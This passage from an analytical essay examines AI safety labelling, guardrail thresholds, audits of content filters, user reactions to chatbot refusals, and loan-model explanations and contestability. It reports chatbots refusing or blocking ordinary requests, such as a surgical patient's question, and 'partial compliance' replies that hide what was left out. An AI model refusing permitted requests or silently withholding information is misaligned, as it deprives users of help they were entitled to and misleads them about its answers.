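Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement in the same data. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something terrible, although the instructions were to judge only the chatbot's reply. Better instructions would fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user. The policy was unclear about whether this was acceptable and needs rewriting. The remaining disagreements reflect different values, and the developer has to decide how to respond. These categories overlap, since clarifying a vague policy often means choosing between values. Oesterling and colleagues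 also seem to have analysed all 123 raters, including the 19 whom the DICES researchers had excluded, so some of the "rules" they found may reflect careless rating.

Random carelessness can't easily explain a large gap between age groups, because people who click at random choose "harmful" about half the time whatever their age. This pulls both groups towards 50% and narrows the gap. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that even board-certified psychiatrists couldn't reliably agree on whether a chatbot's responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to their different clinical frameworks and norms.

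### Groups that disagree among themselves

Three of the 12 older raters saw nothing harmful in the statement about pain. Giving the two groups equal weight makes each older rater, including these three, count about seven times as much as each younger one. It would be wrong to report that "older people" find the statement harmful, or to assume that a particular older patient does.

Demographic groups are a fairly crude guide to what people think. Gordon and colleagues' predictions were off by 0.90 points when their model had no information about the rater, 0.81 when it had the rater's groups, and 0.61 when it could also learn from that person's other ratings. In Ali and colleagues' study, agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic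 Perspectives* (2025) found that demographics predicted the DICES ratings only weakly.

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that the importance of religion to a rater was the best predictor of differences in toxicity ratings, but the subgroups it defined did not agree on which words were toxic. A developer can therefore know that a trait matters without knowing what people with that trait object to.

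Asking raters about their values directly would be better than relying on demographics. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than demographics do, but that this information is expensive and hard to collect at scale. Demographics remain a useful substitute. For the triage vendor, a question such as "Has a doctor or nurse ever not believed you about pain?" would cost almost nothing and would probably identify the people with the most at stake better than age does.

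### Choosing the weights

Any way of weighting people's judgments is a value judgment, including weighting them equally. A simple majority gives a healthy 25-year-old as much say about the statement as a patient whom a nurse may disbelieve because of it. If, as Hansson thinks, people who bear a risk should help set its terms, that is a reason to give the patient more say.

But the same numbers can come from a very different case, such as a joke about a religion that 9 of 12 believers and 22 of 88 others call harmful. Many people who would gladly give older patients extra weight would hesitate to let believers decide which jokes a chatbot may tell. Because the percentages are the same, distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the reasons for the judgments and at what happens to people if the label is wrong. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025)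 allows for treating them differently, because it objects only to suppressing disagreement without justification.

One person, one vote is at least hard to manipulate, whereas a vendor that can choose *w* after seeing the ratings can get whichever label it wants. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately leave a relevant group off a jury, and that a platform could use its jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can object to it, much as American lawyers can object when the other side removes jurors for improper reasons.

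The triage vendor could also publish the 75% and the 25% with the final label. A hospital where most patients are over 65 could then reject a label that came from mostly younger raters.

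## Safeguards and who bears the cost of their errors

Labels like these also affect what safeguards block. Suppose the vendor next builds a chat assistant for patients waiting for an operation, and the woman with stomach pain now needs bowel surgery. The night before she signs the consent form, she asks the assistant what the surgeon will do. The model drafts a good answer, but a safeguard blocks it, and she gets a message telling her to ask her doctor.

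### From a written policy to a blocked answer

The safeguard began as a rule in the hospital's policy that the assistant must not distress patients. Software can't easily apply a rule that vague, so the vendor turned it into a harm category called "graphic medical content", with a definition and examples. A classifier scores each draft answer from 0 to 1 for this category. The vendor set a threshold and chose to block the whole answer when its score is above it, rather than cut some details.

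The policy already leaves out the patient's concern, since it doesn't mention that people want to know what they are agreeing to. The category also fits the policy badly, because a calm account of the operation contains a lot of anatomy, while "You may need a stoma bag for life" contains almost none and could upset her far more.

In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski point out that safeguards run on every message and so tend to rely on fast methods that need little computing power, such as word filters. All three work for Luminos.AI, an AI governance company, and have a commercial interest in the argument. But they are surely right that wrong medical advice can get past a word filter if it sounds plausible and contains no banned words.

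Social media companies have been turning policies into automated rules for longer. In *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 people who work on content moderation in companies or civil society. Blackwell concludes that companies seeking one set of rules for the whole world end up with vague ones that reflect Western assumptions, and that automated enforcement makes the problem worse.

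### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the classifier gives the answer about surgery a score of 0.30 and is well calibrated, so 30 of every 100 answers with this score would distress the patient who asked. Whether to block such answers depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is harmful, *c*_FP the cost of a wrongful block (a false positive) and *c*_FN the cost of a missed harm (a false negative). Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*_FP. Showing the answer is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × *c*_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

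(1 − *p*)*c*_FP < *p* × *c*_FN

Adding *p* × *c*_FP to both sides gives *c*_FP < *p*(*c*_FP + *c*_FN). The rule that minimises expected cost is therefore to block when

*p* > *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN)

The hospital worries about complaints and cancelled operations, and considers distressing a patient nine times as bad as needlessly blocking an answer. But the patient would rather be upset for half an hour than sign a form she doesn't understand.

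| | Cost of a wrongful block | Cost of a missed harm | Blocks above | Expected cost of blocking at 0.30 | Expected cost of showing at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Patient | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

The vendor sets the safeguard's threshold according to how bad the hospital considers each kind of error, so the safeguard blocks an answer that the patient would much rather see. The classifier was right to give this answer a 0.30 probability of being harmful. The hospital would want to block every answer that scores between 0.10 and 0.60, and the patient would want to see them all. Just above 0.10, about nine in ten of the blocked answers are harmless. The hospital considers this acceptable, but it is the patients who go without those answers.

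A better classifier would reduce the number of disputes, because more answers would score near 0 or 1, where both parties would make the same choice. But the vendor would still have to decide whose judgment of how bad each kind of error is to use, which is the problem of inductive risk again.

Asking the patient whether she wants the details might suit both her and the hospital better. If the delay and irritation of being asked amount to a loss of 0.2 for each of them, the hospital prefers asking to blocking (0.7) and the patient prefers it to simply seeing the answer (0.6). This works because she is a good judge of what she can bear and nobody else is at risk.

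### The June 2026 audit

Developers also filter text much earlier, when they choose which web pages a model will learn from. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audits four of these pretraining filters and three guardrail models. Two of the filters are word lists, Hatebase for slurs and Shutterstock for sexual vocabulary. The other two, DOLMA and HateBERT, are classifiers. The guardrails are Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which was released with a research benchmark.

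The researchers took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked for sentences that mention a gender or a part of the world. A mention could be a word such as "Guatemalan" or the name of a person whose gender and birthplace are listed in the database Wikidata. They compared groups using only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The table gives the percentage of each group's sentences that each system flagged.

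| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 | 46.4 |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 | 6.5 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 | 37.9 |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 15.1 |
| DOLMA | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 | 29.0 |
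| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The three guardrails and the list of sexual words flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans much more often than mentions of the comparison groups. The other three filters mostly didn't. Stranisci and colleagues write that all the guardrails were more sensitive to non-binary people than to men, but their table shows that Llama-Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people less often than mentions of men.

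The audit calls this over-flagging, but these percentages can't support that claim. A higher rate is unfair to a group only if its sentences are no more harmful than other groups' sentences, and the researchers didn't compare the groups' harmless sentences separately. Shutterstock's list caught nearly every Central American sentence in the sample, so many of them may come from pornographic pages. If so, the guardrails had some reason to flag them. The sample also can't show how often these systems flag ordinary text about any group.

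Two linguistics undergraduates, a man and a woman who were interns with the research team, judged 500 sentences. For each sentence, they answered yes or no to the question "Would you remove this document?" They could also note what harm might come from keeping it and from removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

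This result does not show that nine in ten flags are wrong. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are likely to be hard cases. The interns also had a different task from the guardrails. A guardrail determines whether a text belongs to a category of harm, and somebody can agree that a sentence advertises cannabis sweets without wanting to delete it. The question invited the interns to weigh the harm of removing a sentence against the harm of leaving it up, and they seem to have considered removal more harmful than the developers did.

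Some of the interns' reasons concerned people a filter might overlook. DOLMA flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it, and one intern wanted to keep it because people with warts would otherwise lose health information. The interns marked 22 sentences to keep because they made sex workers visible, and 41 to remove because they treated sex workers as commodities. Sex workers might judge these sentences differently. Stranisci and colleagues recommend consulting members of the affected groups and plan to use a more diverse set of judges.

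The guardrails often disagreed with one another, partly because they use different harm taxonomies. Among sentences that had passed every filter, 69% of Llama-Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, which feature prominently in Meta's usage policy, while 75% of MD-Judge's flags were for toxicity and the representation of groups. A hospital that chooses a guardrail therefore also chooses the list of harms it covers, probably without having read that list.

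Errors in pretraining filters are especially hard for those affected to notice. If a filter deletes pages about transgender people's health, a transgender patient never sees a refusal. The model was trained on less information relevant to her, and she has nothing specific to complain about.

### What a refusal is like for the user

Researchers can at least observe refusals, and they have begun asking users about them. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people in the United States who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated examples of refusals 3.64 on average, and professionals rated them 4.07. This gap means little because the sample was small and the answers varied widely. Most of the examples came from online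 complaints.

The interviews are more informative. One man told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor, which made him feel infantilised. A chatbot told a woman who was thinking about the ritual use of a prayer, "I can't break curses for you". Another woman, who manages a disability, was distressed when a chatbot refused her request and suggested a walk outside. She was also afraid to call the crisis line that chatbots recommend, because a call can bring the police to the door.

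The professionals mostly defended referring people to human help, since nobody can predict how someone in crisis will take a chatbot's words. One user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later thought it had been right. A safeguard can therefore go against what a person wants in the moment and still serve what he values, though this is much easier when help is nearby.

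Users' reactions also depend on how a chatbot refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to imagine making a series of requests, each with an innocent or a malicious motive, and to rate the replies. Participants liked flat refusals least. Partial compliance, a reply that gives general information but no usable detail, drew reactions less than half as negative. The nine models tested seldom replied this way, and the reward models that developers use in training tended to score such replies low.

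Partial compliance has a drawback that a test of single exchanges can't reveal. By the paper's definition, the reply appears cooperative but is deliberately vague and never mentions that anything is missing. The woman with a disability, a long-time chatbot user, called such soft refusals "camouflage" and preferred blunt ones because she could recognise them. A surgical patient who gets a vague account of her operation may think it is complete. General information is a good substitute only if the assistant tells her that it has left something out.

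User satisfaction is a poor guide to where the threshold should be. Zheng and colleagues found that participants preferred full compliance even when they imagined a malicious motive. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 exchanges each. The exchanges included true and invented answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, although they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the true ones. The refusals were worded as an inability to answer, with no mention of safety, so the result may not fully apply to safeguards. But a vendor that tuned its safeguard to please users would probably help some malicious ones, and might give the patient a confident but false answer about her surgery.

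Explaining refusals also has limits. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that earlier studies found users generally prefer refusals that give a reason and an alternative. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a reason made people more satisfied when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent, so a hospital with a threshold of 0.10 can't fix the problem by wording its refusals more politely.

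### Safety designed somewhere else

The people in both American studies could use a chatbot in a language it handles well. Chandran's *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (2026), published by the news outlet Rest of World, covers users who often can't. According to a summary of that report in Jordan News, *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* (2026), companies judge their models largely by standards from rich countries, and filters that catch harmful requests in English can be easier to get around in other languages. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous pesticides".

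Mistranslation is a fault in the system rather than in a safeguard, but it can cause both kinds of safeguard error. A filter might block a mistranslated question about antibiotics as a question about poison, or fail to flag a mistranslated cry for help.

Safeguards don't always protect English speakers better than speakers of other languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. Twenty-two of the configurations were more vulnerable to harmful requests in English than in languages with little training data. Bad translations of the test prompts also explained some of the most extreme gaps between languages. A hospital therefore can't infer from the language alone how well a safeguard works.

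Even if safeguards worked equally well in every language, people would still disagree about what they should block. Orembo (2026) objects in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that plans for shared international testing assume countries already agree on what safety is. A filter could catch the same harms in Tigrinya as in English and still miss the ones that most concern people in Eritrea.

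### Letting people set their own safeguards

If the hospital and the patient have different thresholds, the obvious reply is to let the patient use hers. Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, built a system called PRISM that does this for hateful posts online. It keeps a separate threshold for each user on ten scales, such as insult, violence and dehumanisation. New users start with the median threshold of the population. When a user flags a post whose severity *s* is below her current threshold *t*, the system lowers the threshold to

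(1 − α)*t* + α*s*

where α falls from about 0.3 for a new user to 0.1 after 100 posts. If a new user with a threshold of 0.50 flags a post with a severity of 0.30, her threshold drops to about 0.44, and the system will be quicker to hide similar posts. If she leaves a severe post unflagged, her threshold rises. The researchers report that PRISM was up to 32% more accurate than systems that treat everyone alike.

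*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) presents a browser extension that lets people describe in ordinary words what they want to avoid. The researchers first interviewed 12 people who can be hurt by posts that are otherwise harmless. One woman had recently miscarried and dreaded friends' pregnancy announcements. A man with binge-eating disorder wanted to see his friends but not the food in their photographs. No general policy would ban either kind of post. The extension alters only the distressing part of a post, for instance by redrawing a bowl of food as an impressionist painting. In two user studies, it gave people a greater sense of control and safety.

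These systems account for individual differences that a single threshold can't, but they also make work for people who are already suffering. PRISM doesn't fully rely on a profile until it has data on 100 posts, so somebody who is sensitive to hatred has to read some of it to teach the system what to hide. The woman who miscarried has to describe her loss to software, which then holds a record of what hurts her most. Better default settings could reduce this work, but they would again come from other people's preferences.

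A personal filter also can't protect anyone who isn't using it. If a woman hides posts that threaten her, her neighbours can still read them. In the emergency department, the nurse is the user and the patient has no settings. Suppose the triage assistant is about to tell the nurse that an older patient is probably exaggerating her pain. For the nurse, losing a useful remark does 3 units of harm and reading a misleading one does 2. The nurse would therefore block the remark only if the probability that it was misleading was above 0.60. If a misleading remark also does 25 units of harm to the patient, the threshold falls to 3/(3 + 2 + 25) = 0.10. At a probability of 0.30, a safeguard personalised to the nurse would let the remark through, and the patient would bear most of the harm if it was misleading.

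### Minimum protections for everyone

The main reason to have some safeguards that no user can switch off is to protect third parties. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh accept this and assume that platforms must remove clearly illegal material, such as images of child abuse or credible incitement to violence. PRISM is also meant to work within a platform's general safety standards.

There is also a case for protecting users from some of their own choices. A person in crisis may turn off a safeguard that they would be glad of the next day. The man who was angry with ChatGPT was later glad of its safeguard. Many other users will never open the settings page. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, whatever those users have chosen.

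Tang and colleagues worry that such laws encourage standard replies that are legally safe but don't help the user. This is a good objection to a law that prescribes the reply in detail, but a weaker one to a law that requires only an offer of help. One professional in the study suggested asking the user which of two crisis services they would be more likely to contact, which keeps the protection and gives the user a choice.

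Every uniform rule weighs errors the same way for people whom those errors affect differently, so the list should probably be short. The strongest candidates are harms that are irreversible or fall on someone other than the user. Distress at reading about one's own surgery is neither, so the hospital could let the patient set that threshold. Remarks that might lead a nurse to disbelieve the patient belong on the list.

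Applying the same rule to everyone also doesn't guarantee equal protection. If the safeguard misses 2% of suicidal messages in English and 20% in Tigrinya, it protects patients who write in Tigrinya much less. The hospital could instead require the vendor to keep the rate of missed harms below a fixed limit in every language its patients use. It could set a similar limit on how often the safeguard blocks harmless messages, measured separately for those that mention groups such as transgender people.

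## Model explanations and what affected people want to know

Organisations use model explanations to tell people why a system treated them as it did, which even a well-chosen safeguard doesn't do. Researchers often use loans as the example, because a loan decision is a yes or a no and depends on facts that are easy to list.

Suppose the daughter of the woman with stomach pain applies for a loan to adapt her house so her mother can live there after the operation. She earns $40,000 a year and, according to the bank's records, owes $12,000. The bank's model estimates the probability that she will repay at 0.50. The bank refuses her because it only approves applicants above 0.60, a threshold that reflects how it weighs bad loans against lost customers.

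### Three explanations of one refusal

The simple model that LIME fits to slightly altered versions of her application is a linear equation

*g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*_d *z*_d

where *z*₁ to *z*_d are the *d* inputs of an altered application *z*. If the bank's model gives that application a score of *p̂*(*z*), LIME chooses the weights *w* that make the average of (*g*(*z*) − *p̂*(*z*))² as small as possible. Suppose that in her case, with amounts in thousands of dollars, the result is

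*g* = 0.34 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt

For people like her, an extra $1,000 of income raises the score by about 0.01, and an extra $1,000 of debt lowers it by about 0.02.

To divide the gap between her score and the average among the inputs, SHAP uses Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a payoff fairly among players. Let *v*(*S*) be the average score when the inputs in a set *S* have her values and the rest come from other applicants. The Shapley value of input *j* is

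φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs. With two inputs, this is just the average of two differences. Suppose the average score is 0.70. It falls to 0.64 with only her income filled in, to 0.58 with only her debt, and to 0.50 with both. Her debt lowers the score by 0.12 if it comes first and by 0.14 if it comes after her income, so its Shapley value is −0.13. The value for income is −0.07. Together they account for the whole gap, since 0.70 − 0.13 − 0.07 = 0.50.

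A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant *x*′ who is most similar to her but whom the bank would have approved:

minimise ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ subject to *p̂*(*x*′) > 0.60

If LIME's equation fits the model well over this range, the applicant would be approved with either a debt of $6,000, which gives a score of 0.62, or an income of $51,000, which gives 0.61. Which change is smaller depends on how the bank measures the distance ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ between two applicants.

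### Reading too much into them

The daughter will probably want to use the counterfactual as a plan. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, write that an applicant who does this naturally assumes that paying off even more debt would also work, and that the advice will still hold after other things about her have changed. If she needs two years to repay $6,000, she will be two years older and perhaps in a different job. A complicated model may treat that person quite differently, and the counterfactual includes no warning of this.

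SHAP is even easier to misread. In a heart disease example from Günther and colleagues, older patients have higher Shapley values for age, so a doctor might conclude that the model predicts higher risk as age increases. But when the researchers raised one patient's age and kept the other inputs the same, the predicted risk fell. Changing the age had also changed the Shapley values of the other inputs, which a plot of the values for age doesn't show. This problem disappears if the model adds up a separate contribution from each input. Some organisations choose models simple enough to read directly, as Amsterdam did when it tried to screen welfare claims.

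Günther and colleagues propose that whoever supplies an explanation should also state its limits. Their sample card for a refused applicant advises saving 100 marks. It adds that the advice holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that changing jobs might alter the result. This seems a clear improvement, though their paper doesn't test whether such cards reduce misunderstandings.

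### What people ask instead

All these explanations show how inputs affect a score, but affected people also ask about other things. In *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 24 German-speaking people with little or no experience of AI questioned a researcher about a system for half an hour and then voted on whether to adopt it. Half considered an algorithm that Austria had developed, but never used, for predicting job-seekers' chances of finding work. The other half considered a wristband that detects when an older person falls. The participants included job-seekers, job counsellors, pensioners and care workers. Halfway through, the researcher gave them a list of questions that AI specialists had suggested.

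The resulting catalogue, the XAI Novice Question Bank, sorts their questions into four groups.

| Topic | Number asked | Example | What LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical specifications | 187 | What features does the system consider, and why? | Which inputs affected one result, but not why the developer included them |
| Use in practice | 89 | How is the system integrated into existing structures? | Nothing |
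| Context | 69 | What is the intention of deploying it? | Nothing |
| Data | 43 | Are the data correct, representative and safe? | Nothing directly |

(The paper gives 69 as the total for context, but the numbers for its subtopics add up to 78.)

Technical questions are the largest group, but participants asked many of them only after reading the specialists' list. Without that list, a larger share of their questions would probably have been about use and context. Most of the technical questions about which features the system considers, however, came up before anyone saw the list.

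People's questions also depended on the system. They asked whether they could shower with the wristband. Their questions about the employment algorithm were more often about what the agency was trying to achieve and how the software would affect conversations between counsellors and job-seekers. One counsellor asked what the input "regional labor market" meant and, on learning that it also stood in for where a person lives, called it discriminatory. LIME could have given that input a weight, but the counsellor's objection depended on knowing what the input represented.

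People who want to challenge a decision need something more specific. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. They imagined getting a letter from their city that accused them of renting illegally, warned of a fine of up to €21,750, and mentioned that the city used AI to detect such cases. The interviewers based the letter on a system that Amsterdam had proposed but not put into use. They also showed participants an information sheet with a SHAP-style explanation, in which the street code added 3.87 to the risk, an anonymous report added 2.5 and the floor area added 0.63.

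All the participants wanted most to know why the system had flagged them, including which rule they had broken and what evidence the city had. The list of numbers didn't explain this. One participant wanted to hear "the things I have actually missed" and added, "Don't give me these numbers." The complaint is reasonable, because a street code may help to predict illegal renting but can't show that a particular owner rented illegally, and an owner who has done nothing wrong can't rebut it.

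Participants who knew little about AI mostly didn't care how the system worked, because they couldn't see how knowing would help them. Those who knew more wanted information about the data so that they could raise concerns about bias or privacy. Only people with experience of AI fairness saw a use for details of the model. Some participants doubted that one person could successfully challenge the system itself and thought that people who had received the same letter should challenge it together. Many wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. Participants broadly agreed that correcting the software's mistakes shouldn't be their job.

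All 21 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and none was facing a real fine. A few said they wouldn't have looked at the information sheet outside an interview, although some participants thought of objections to the system only after reading it. Many people who receive such a letter would probably need more help than these participants did.

### Explanations as a help in forming a view

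Explanations can still be useful to people who aren't contesting anything. In the study of the employment algorithm and the wristband, nine of the 24 participants became more confident in their vote after hearing the researcher's answers. Only four thought they understood the system better, and six thought they understood it less well. One job-seeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." This person may well have learned more than the participants whose rating of their own understanding stayed the same.

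*Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, asked eight focus groups and 12 individuals without AI expertise to use explanations to learn about a system and reach a decision on it. People in groups worked out together what the explanations meant, but they also relied heavily on the group's social dynamics. People on their own could concentrate better, but had nobody to discuss the system with. A hospital that wanted patients' views on its triage assistant might therefore let them read the explanations alone before meeting as a group.

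This is good evidence that explanations can help people without technical training form a view. But the explanations answered people's questions on four kinds of topic, and a list of Shapley values alone would have given participants much less to discuss. People can also form a view without having any effect on the system. One job-seeker in the earlier study thought the system served the job agency's interests rather than his or her own, and some participants expected not to care about the system even if the agency used it on them.

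### Getting a yes next time, or reversing the no

If the daughter thinks the bank was right to refuse, she needs recourse, which is advice on what to change before she applies again. If she thinks it was wrong, she needs contestability, the ability to challenge the decision and have it reversed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that researchers have worked out recourse in detail but neglected contestability, partly because nobody had defined it precisely enough to implement. They start by distinguishing the bank's actual decision from two others it might have made.

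Suppose the bank's record is out of date because the daughter has since paid off $7,000 of her debt and now owes $5,000. Let *y* be 1 if she would repay the loan and 0 if she wouldn't. Her true details are *x* and the details on file are *x̃*. The true probability that people with her details repay is *p*(*x*), and the model's estimate is *p̂*. The bank's threshold τ is 0.60, and a decision of 1 means approval.

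| Decision | Definition | In her case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | *d*\* = *y* | She would repay | Approve |
| Epistemically correct | *d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ, otherwise 0 | *p*(*x*) = 0.65 | Approve |
| Actual | *d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, otherwise 0 | *p̂*(*x̃*) = 0.50 | Refuse |

The normatively correct decision follows the bank's basic principle of lending to people who will repay. Nobody can know in advance who will repay, so the bank relies on a probability and accepts some errors. The epistemically correct decision is the best one the bank can make with the facts it has chosen to consider. Of 100 approved applicants whose true probability of repaying is 0.65, about 35 will default, and approving those 35 was epistemically correct but normatively incorrect.

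On this account, a decision is contestable if it differs from either of these standards. The bank should then reverse it if the applicant can produce the evidence.

### An error somewhere nearby

Many scholars have hoped that explanations would supply that evidence. If an explanation conflicts with common sense, the thought goes, then something must be wrong with the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues found a striking case in a well-known set of German credit data. Their model refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more money should help. (They had deliberately trained an overcomplicated model, which was right 68% of the time. Approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.)

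The absurdity shows that the model is wrong somewhere, but the mistake could be the approval at 1,382 marks. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general point with an invented model. Suppose each applicant has a credit rating *x* between 0 and 1, people with rating *x* repay with probability *x*, and the bank approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2*x* for ratings below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* for the rest. An applicant with a rating of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. The counterfactual is that the bank would have approved someone with a rating of 0.26, whose estimate is 0.52. Two such similar people ought to get the same decision, but the error is in approving the person at 0.26, so the applicant at 0.20 has no grounds for complaint.

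LIME provides even weaker evidence. For an applicant with a rating of 0.60, it would show that a higher rating lowers the score, when a higher rating should raise it. The model's estimates around that rating are wrong, but all its decisions for ratings between 0.50 and 0.70 are correct. A conflict between LIME and common sense therefore shows only that some nearby estimate is inaccurate, as is true of most models.

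Both arguments assume that common sense is right, but it is often wrong. A bank that refuses a 17-year-old and approves an otherwise identical 18-year-old is treating similar people differently for a good reason, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues then identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision by the bank's own standards.

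One ground for challenging the decision is an error in the applicant's data. If the model receives the daughter's true debt of $5,000, her score rises to 0.64 and the bank should approve her. The bank could object only by questioning its own model. To find such errors, people need to see the data the bank holds about them and be able to test the model with different values.

Another is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the bank's records were right after all, and it trains 100 models in the same way with different arbitrary choices. If 60 refuse her and 40 approve her, then at least 40% of the models are wrong about her, whatever the right decision is. In general, the share that is wrong is at least

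θ = min(share that approve, share that refuse)

The disagreement shows that her result depended heavily on which model the bank happened to pick. It doesn't show that her refusal has at least a 40% chance of being wrong, because if refusing her is correct, the 40 models that would have approved her are mistaken. The disagreement is a strong reason for a person to look at her case again, but a weaker reason to approve the loan outright.

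The third kind is overruling evidence, a relevant fact that the model doesn't take into account. The daughter may have signed a contract for a better-paid job, just as a student accused of cheating may have handwritten notes and early drafts. The refusal could then be wrong given everything the bank now knows, even if it was correct given the facts the model used. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice the bank has no model that accepts job contracts, so an employee has to judge how much the new job matters, and the two sides will probably negotiate.

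### Objections to the bank's own rules

This framework takes the decision maker's norms as given, so "normatively correct" means correct by the bank's principles, whether or not those principles are good. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this. A student might argue that schools shouldn't punish the use of AI in exams, or that a school accepts too high a risk of accusing innocent people. The framework leaves out such objections, which concern the norm itself or the threshold.

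They sensibly set this limit because most disputes never reach a court and a bank can hardly refuse to follow its own rules. They acknowledge that people can also object on ethical grounds, for example because the data reflect past discrimination, but leave these objections to the large literature on fairness.

But the limit excludes much of what people care about. Suppose the daughter's income is low because she worked part-time for three years to look after her mother. She may think it unfair for a bank to count this against her, even if people with her income default more often. Under the framework, if her data are accurate, equally good models agree about her, and she has nothing to add, the refusal is epistemically correct and she has no case. Her mother wants a person to hear her out before anything ranks her, but she would have no case either, because she isn't claiming that the ranking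 was wrong. Several of the home owners wanted to question whether the city could lawfully use AI at all, which is also outside the framework.

### Enough for a second look

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) propose a less demanding standard. They count a decision as contestable if a person can get evidence strong enough to trigger a review, even if it isn't strong enough to overturn the decision. By this standard, some counterfactuals are useful on their own. For example, an applicant who learns that she would have been offered an interview had she been white can demand a review.

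This case also shows a gap in the argument about nearby errors. If two job applicants differ only in race, treating them differently is wrong regardless of which one deserved the interview, whereas different results for two similar loan applicants leave open which result was the mistake. A counterfactual can therefore support an objection to how a decision maker chooses, as long as the law or another accepted rule already forbids choosing that way. It wouldn't help the daughter, because no such rule stops banks from considering income.

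Huang and Grote are nevertheless fairly pessimistic about counterfactuals as organisations now use them. A refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, and whoever chooses among them can leave out the awkward ones. One explanation can rarely both advise an applicant and reveal discrimination, because advice should mention things she can change, such as debt, while evidence of discrimination involves things she can't, such as race or age. Testing each protected characteristic separately can also miss discrimination. A model might reject an applicant who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. With three such characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

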